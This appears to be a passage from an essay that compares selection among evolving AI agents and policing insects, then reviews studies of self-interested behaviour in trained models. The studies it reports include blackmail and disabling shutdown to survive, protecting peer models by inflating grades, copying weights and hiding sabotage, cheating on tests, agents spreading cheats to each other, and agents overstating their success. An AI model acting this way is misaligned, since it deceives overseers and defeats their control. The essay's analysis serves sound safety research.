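Small populations that keep mutating will occasionally cross these thresholds by chance, more easily into selfishness than out of it. In the model, with ten farms and very rare mutations in either direction, the population consists of norm enforcers only about 0.2 per cent of the time.

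The conditional rule is meant to remove this disadvantage. In the model, conditional enforcers stop sharing and enforcing when they are in the minority, so they can compete with selfish agents on equal terms until they recover. If their thresholds are high enough and mutations are very rare and equally likely in both directions, everyone is a conditional enforcer at least half the time. In the experiment, conditional enforcers did less well, probably because there are many more ways to weaken a promise to people than to restore it. They also kept sharing something with selfish partners, unlike conditional enforcers in the model.

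Chassang assumed that sharing hinders expansion, since he made expansion depend on the beer that agents keep. He also assumed that people take no part after writing the first constitutions. Even without competition, editing could have eroded the promise to share. In each round, every farm had a one in four chance of having one of its ten possible principles rewritten from scratch. Any given principle therefore had a 2.5 per cent chance of being rewritten in each round, and about a 92 per cent chance of being rewritten at least once over 100 rounds.

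Unlike Pilgrim and colleagues, Chassang had no neutral condition in which farms spread regardless of their investment, so we cannot tell how much of the decline came from selection and how much from editing. The differences between the four groups are better evidence, because all of them went through the same editing. Chassang found the same order with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with shares of 17, 25, 27 and 34 per cent.

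### Enforcers and policing insects

Chassang's enforcers resemble policing insects in that both act against selfishness through selection. A selfish principle becomes rarer only if the agents that hold it win fewer farms, because expecting punishment does not make his agents start sharing. Egg-eating in honey bees works in much the same way, by making genes for laying less successful.

Policing insects and AI enforcers protect very different things. Policing insects spread their own genes, either by making room for closer relatives or by making the colony more productive. When an AI enforcer refuses a trade, it loses its own beer for that round to defend a rule that benefits people. The beer people drink does not help the enforcer or any other agent win farms.

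Selection between insect colonies favours restraint, but selection both within and between groups works against farms that share beer with people. A farm that shares loses ground to its neighbours, and a population of such farms would also grow more slowly than a separate population of selfish ones. Competition between groups can favour altruism in insects and robots, but here it would add to the disadvantage of sharing. Chassang makes a similar contrast with human societies, where people who punish selfishness can help their group outcompete others.

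In Chassang's experiment, sharing can benefit agents only because enforcers make it a condition of trade, and only while there are enough enforcers. The agents must also need each other. A farm that grew both barley and hops could ignore the enforcers, and Chassang accepts that his approach would fail if a few integrated producers took over the economy.

In one respect, his agents have an easier task than insects, because they can read each other's constitutions, while ants and bees have to judge eggs mainly by smell. Real AI agents might publish one set of principles and act on another, and enforcers would then face the same problem as the buyers in Ely and Szentes's model.

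Enforcement also continued after much of the sharing it was meant to protect had stopped. Many agents were still refusing trades at the end of the experiment, when people received little of the beer. Similarly, one honey bee colony kept policing after it had permanently lost its queen.

People could make sharing help an agent reproduce, which it otherwise doesn't do. If they gave each agent new farms in proportion to the beer it gave them, an agent that kept everything would get none, whether or not other agents were willing to trade with it.

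## Signs of self-interest in trained AI models

Experiments on evolving agents show which tendencies would spread under selection, but most models people use today come from ordinary training. Since 2025, researchers have given such models chances to avoid shutdown, protect another model or cheat for a better score, and many have done so. This behavior looks like self-interest, but it has at least four possible explanations.

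| Explanation | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation as a means to a task | A model resists shutdown because it could not finish its work | The resistance stops once the task is complete or another agent can finish it |
| Imitation of human text | A model acts like a machine in a science fiction story | The behaviour changes with the texts in its training or the character it plays |
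| A rewarded tendency | Similar conduct earned reward in training | The behaviour becomes more common during reinforcement learning |
| An artefact of the test | A model misreads its instructions or treats the scenario as a game | The behaviour disappears with clearer instructions or in real use |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, a model might pick up a habit from stories and keep it because the habit never reduced its reward.

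### Avoiding shutdown

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic studied what it called agentic misalignment by putting its own and other companies' models into fictional ethical dilemmas. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of runs.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated whether training had accidentally rewarded such conduct or produced it as a side effect of teaching other skills. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, while in the test the model worked by itself with software tools. Lacking relevant training, it seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as human writers might.

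Experiments support the imitation explanation. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. Although the stories were not specifically about blackmail, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. If reward were the cause, reinforcement learning should have made the models worse, but it did not. Imitation is the best-supported explanation for these models, though other companies' models may differ.

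The same work shows that a good test score can mislead. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent, while examples that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

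According to BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, the research group Palisade reported in September 2025 that several models in its experiments sometimes bypassed a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that ambiguous instructions explained this behavior better than self-preservation did.

Ambiguous instructions can't fully explain why some models resist shutdown. In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, Palisade tried several wordings, including one that told the model that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Clearer wording reduced the resistance but didn't end it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports that some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97 per cent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to.

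But the resistance varied greatly between models and depended on details of the prompt. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. A strong drive to survive would not obviously depend on where the instruction appeared. A habit of finishing tasks fits the results somewhat better, since the shutdown threatened to interrupt unfinished work. Researchers could test between these explanations by telling the model that another system will complete the task. A model that cares only about the task should then allow the shutdown, while one that values its own survival should still resist.

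Imitation may also contribute. A reader of Palisade's post pointed out that texts about AIs refusing shutdown have become more common, so newer models may have been trained on more of them. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model with and without such texts.

### Protecting other models

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested whether eight models would protect another AI agent without being asked. In some scenarios, the model graded an agent whose work deserved to fail, and a failing grade would get the agent shut down. In others, the model managed files on a server that held the agent's weights. A record of past collaboration described the agent as cooperative, average or uncooperative.

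All eight models sometimes protected the other agent by inflating its grades, disabling the shutdown, pretending to comply or copying its weights to another server. They did this more often for cooperative agents, at rates of up to 99 per cent, but also for uncooperative ones.

A replication on LessWrong, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models and found effects in the same direction in most scenarios. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they retested Gemini with the same set-up, so the exact rates may not be stable.

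The replication then replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested this way protected humans and AI agents to a similar extent, so they showed no clear sign of the kin favouritism that Hendrycks considered possible.

*I'm Sorry HAL, I Can't Say That* (2026), a Duke University post, suggests two other causes. Models may have absorbed human loyalty from their training text, or they may be overapplying a rule against causing harm. Shutdown would harm both cooperative and uncooperative agents, so a rule against harm should lead models to protect them equally. Because the models protected cooperative agents more, loyalty seems to be at least part of the explanation. The harm explanation better fits the cases where Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 openly refused a task because they considered the shutdown unethical.

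Misunderstanding explains little of the behaviour in at least one model. When Kimi K2.5 copied weights against instructions, its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict with those instructions and justified the action in 99 per cent of cases. However, the scenario was artificial, and the percentage depends on another AI model's classification of the reasoning.

The replication also followed a small model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. The combined rate of misconduct hardly changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 per cent, but copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 per cent, while behaving well only when monitored rose from 0.7 to 5.0 per cent. The tendency was therefore present after the first stage, in which the model learned from example answers, and later training seems mostly to have changed the form it took. This is one small model, and larger ones might develop differently.

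Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe a fictional scenario in which protecting a model meant sabotaging research. An AI agent works on a project to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent has objected that the model would lose its ability to withdraw consent, and the project leader has overruled it. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models.

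Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. Nine of the 11 models other than Gemini stopped or altered the work without permission in 5 to 13 runs each, but told the team.

The objection in this scenario was about another model's welfare, so an agent could act on it without seeking its own advantage. Lynch and colleagues also warn against ranking models by these rates, because they searched for scenarios that produced misconduct and adjusted this one mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A similar search aimed at another model might have found that model's weak points instead.

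### Cheating for a passing score

Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the job properly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and the company repeats each scenario five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Gray Swan tested 20 models, and the table gives some of the results.

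| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating in these tests includes causing harm while pursuing a goal. In one case, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The agent harmed others, as a selfish worker insect does, but gained only a completed task.

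Cheating rates differ almost as much between Google's models as across the whole table, so training does not inevitably produce heavy cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, supports this. The institute found that every model it checked sometimes cheated on hacking exercises, but that more capable models did not consistently cheat more. It attributes much of the difference between models to how developers trained them. When asked afterwards, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

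Some cheating could result from unclear rules. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three prompts. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 per cent with no rule against cheating to 8.5 per cent with the strictest prompt. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four models cheated more when given a stricter prompt. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, so the improvement may have come from clearer rules or from the threat. Only an improvement from clearer rules would suggest that the models had misunderstood what was allowed.

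Instructions helped even less in an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results for one task. The model cheated in 80 per cent of runs with the original prompt, 80 per cent when told not to cheat, and 95 per cent when told to use only methods the designer probably intended.

Models also cheat more on some tasks when honest work is unlikely to succeed, which suggests that cheating is often a way to finish the task. Rogero cites a benchmark on which models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes began to cheat on harder versions. *Reward Hacking* includes notes on Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to these notes, the model cheated at rates of 37.5 and 20.0 per cent under two conditions on coding problems with no honest solution,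 the lowest rates of any model in the comparison.

The clearest evidence that reward itself matters comes from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whom a model follows when its grader and its developer want different things. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred a certain way of writing loops in code and that the developer preferred another. The other copy learned the reverse. For either style of loop,

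grader gap = how often the model uses it when the grader prefers it − how often it does when the developer prefers it.

If the two rates were 80 and 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 percentage points. It would be zero for a model that ignored both preferences, and negative for one that sided with the developer.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The grader gap grew as training went on, while the gap between two authorities that weren't graders, such as the user and the developer, stayed near zero. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task. Later in training, whether it kept the promise depended much more on which choice it thought the grader rewarded.

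Imitation and misunderstanding cannot easily explain a change that appears during reinforcement learning and applies only to graders. The result does not show whether the model valued reward for its own sake or sought approval to protect some other goal. In the behavioral selection model, an AI with the first motive is a fitness-seeker and one with the second is a schemer.

Agents can also learn to cheat from each other without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. A third of agents cheated when the shared record of their team's work was empty, and 94 per cent cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. On a new problem, the rate of cheating was 70 per cent among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent among those that had seen an empty record.

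Catching the cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34 per cent of the agents that saw it went on to cheat. Unlike an egg that nestmates have eaten, a rejected cheat can still spread as long as other agents can read it, so deleting it from the shared record might work better.

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 went much further in pursuit of a score. METR and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, investigated the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on every task in their evaluation within four hours. About 1,200 of them used the message board over a week, and they spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats.

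### Whether cheating leads to wider misconduct

In November 2025, Anthropic found evidence that learning to cheat can make a model less trustworthy in general. Its researchers trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat, then on real coding tasks where cheating earned reward. As Rogero reports, the model also became much more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training with human feedback removed this behavior from ordinary conversations but not from more complex tasks.

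Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misconduct. This is hard to explain if reward alone caused the misconduct, because cheating earned the same reward with or without permission. Perhaps a model that cheats against instructions learns to play a character that breaks rules, and so does other things such a character would do.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov rewarded two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, for cheating on a wide range of coding tasks, without first giving them documents about cheating. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" beforehand. They also cheated more on new tasks, mostly ones that resembled the training tasks. But the training produced almost no wider misconduct on six behavioural tests, including tests for sabotage, helping malicious users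 and interfering with monitors.

Yudelson and Ivanov even tried to produce wider misconduct by forbidding the models to cheat while still rewarding cheating. The models briefly cheated less, then resumed, but still did not misbehave in other ways. UK AISI tried to reproduce Anthropic's result and found some wider misconduct, but only in some models and training runs.

The documents may explain the difference, because they could teach a model to associate cheating with other bad traits. Yudelson and Ivanov's models were not immune to broad misalignment, since both developed it when trained on examples of bad conduct. But their reinforcement learning may have been too weak or too focused on coding to produce it. Training identical models with the same rewards, with and without the documents, would distinguish between these explanations.

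The null result has a parallel in bee colonies, where selection can favour egg-laying without favouring every other selfish act. Similarly, rewarding a model for cheating on coding tasks can strengthen cheating without giving the model a general concern for its own advantage.

### When a model suspects a test

Observing a model when its work appears to go unchecked is the equivalent of removing a bee colony's queen. But the model may detect that researchers have staged the situation, in which case its behaviour shows only what it does in tests.

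Models that recognise a test do not always behave better. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the project in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. With so few runs, the difference means little. Gemini may have treated the scenario as a game, or it may have recognised the test in more runs than it mentioned.

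Accidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests gave more direct evidence. Four Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and the models attacked real computer systems. Anthropic at first believed that the models had mistaken real targets for simulated ones. After a longer investigation, it concluded that some of their reasoning had been biased towards whatever let them continue.

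Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the targets were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

The other models responded to different information. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, though it continued in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company but assumed it had permission. It attacked much less often in reruns with clues that it lacked permission.

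So a model's statement that it is in a test is poor evidence of what controls its behaviour. The incidents also don't point to self-preservation. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to hide evidence, and attributed the attacks to biased reasoning and recklessness. The attacks happened outside a simulation, so they can't be explained as misconduct that occurs only in artificial settings, although the models did have instructions to hack something.

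In a simulated version of the episode, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated. They may be safer, but this comparison cannot show how they would act if they believed the targets were real.

Studying ordinary use avoids some of these problems, because nobody has designed the situation as a test. Rogero describes a study by the research organisation Transluce, which found coding agents overstating their success or weakening checks on their work in real sessions. Nearly 2 per cent of the sessions contained severe cases. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 user complaints, of which 43 per cent involve agents doing more than people asked and 6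 per cent involve reward hacking. Doing more than asked is a different problem from an agent serving itself. The complaints are also unverified, and users are unlikely to notice a well-hidden cheat.

### Disposition and interest in a trained model

All these tests measure whether a model behaves selflessly, at least in the situations they cover. A test of whether a model is disposed to be selfless would remove penalties, but Kouremetis's strictest prompt added one, so the lower cheating rate is partly evidence about the effect of enforcement.

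Højmark and colleagues came closer to testing the model's disposition, because they changed what it believed about its grader and kept the task the same. A model that keeps a promise only when it thinks the grader rewards honesty does not have an honest disposition. But both copies of the model still believed that a grader was rewarding something. A third copy, trained to believe that nobody graded this kind of task, would show what the model does without that influence.

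None of the tests directly measures interest in the evolutionary sense. A copy of a model that avoids shutdown for an hour does not pass anything on just by doing so. To show that models have such an interest in resisting shutdown, researchers would need to find that resistance makes a model's tendencies more likely to survive in its successors.

The growing grader gap is some evidence of a divergent interest, because reinforcement learning strengthened a tendency to follow the grader against the developer's wishes. Something similar may have happened in the months before the Hugging Face attack. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for over two months while OpenAI, unaware, kept training them. If the exploits raised their scores, training would have made later versions more inclined to break the rules, even if no agent cared about its own survival.
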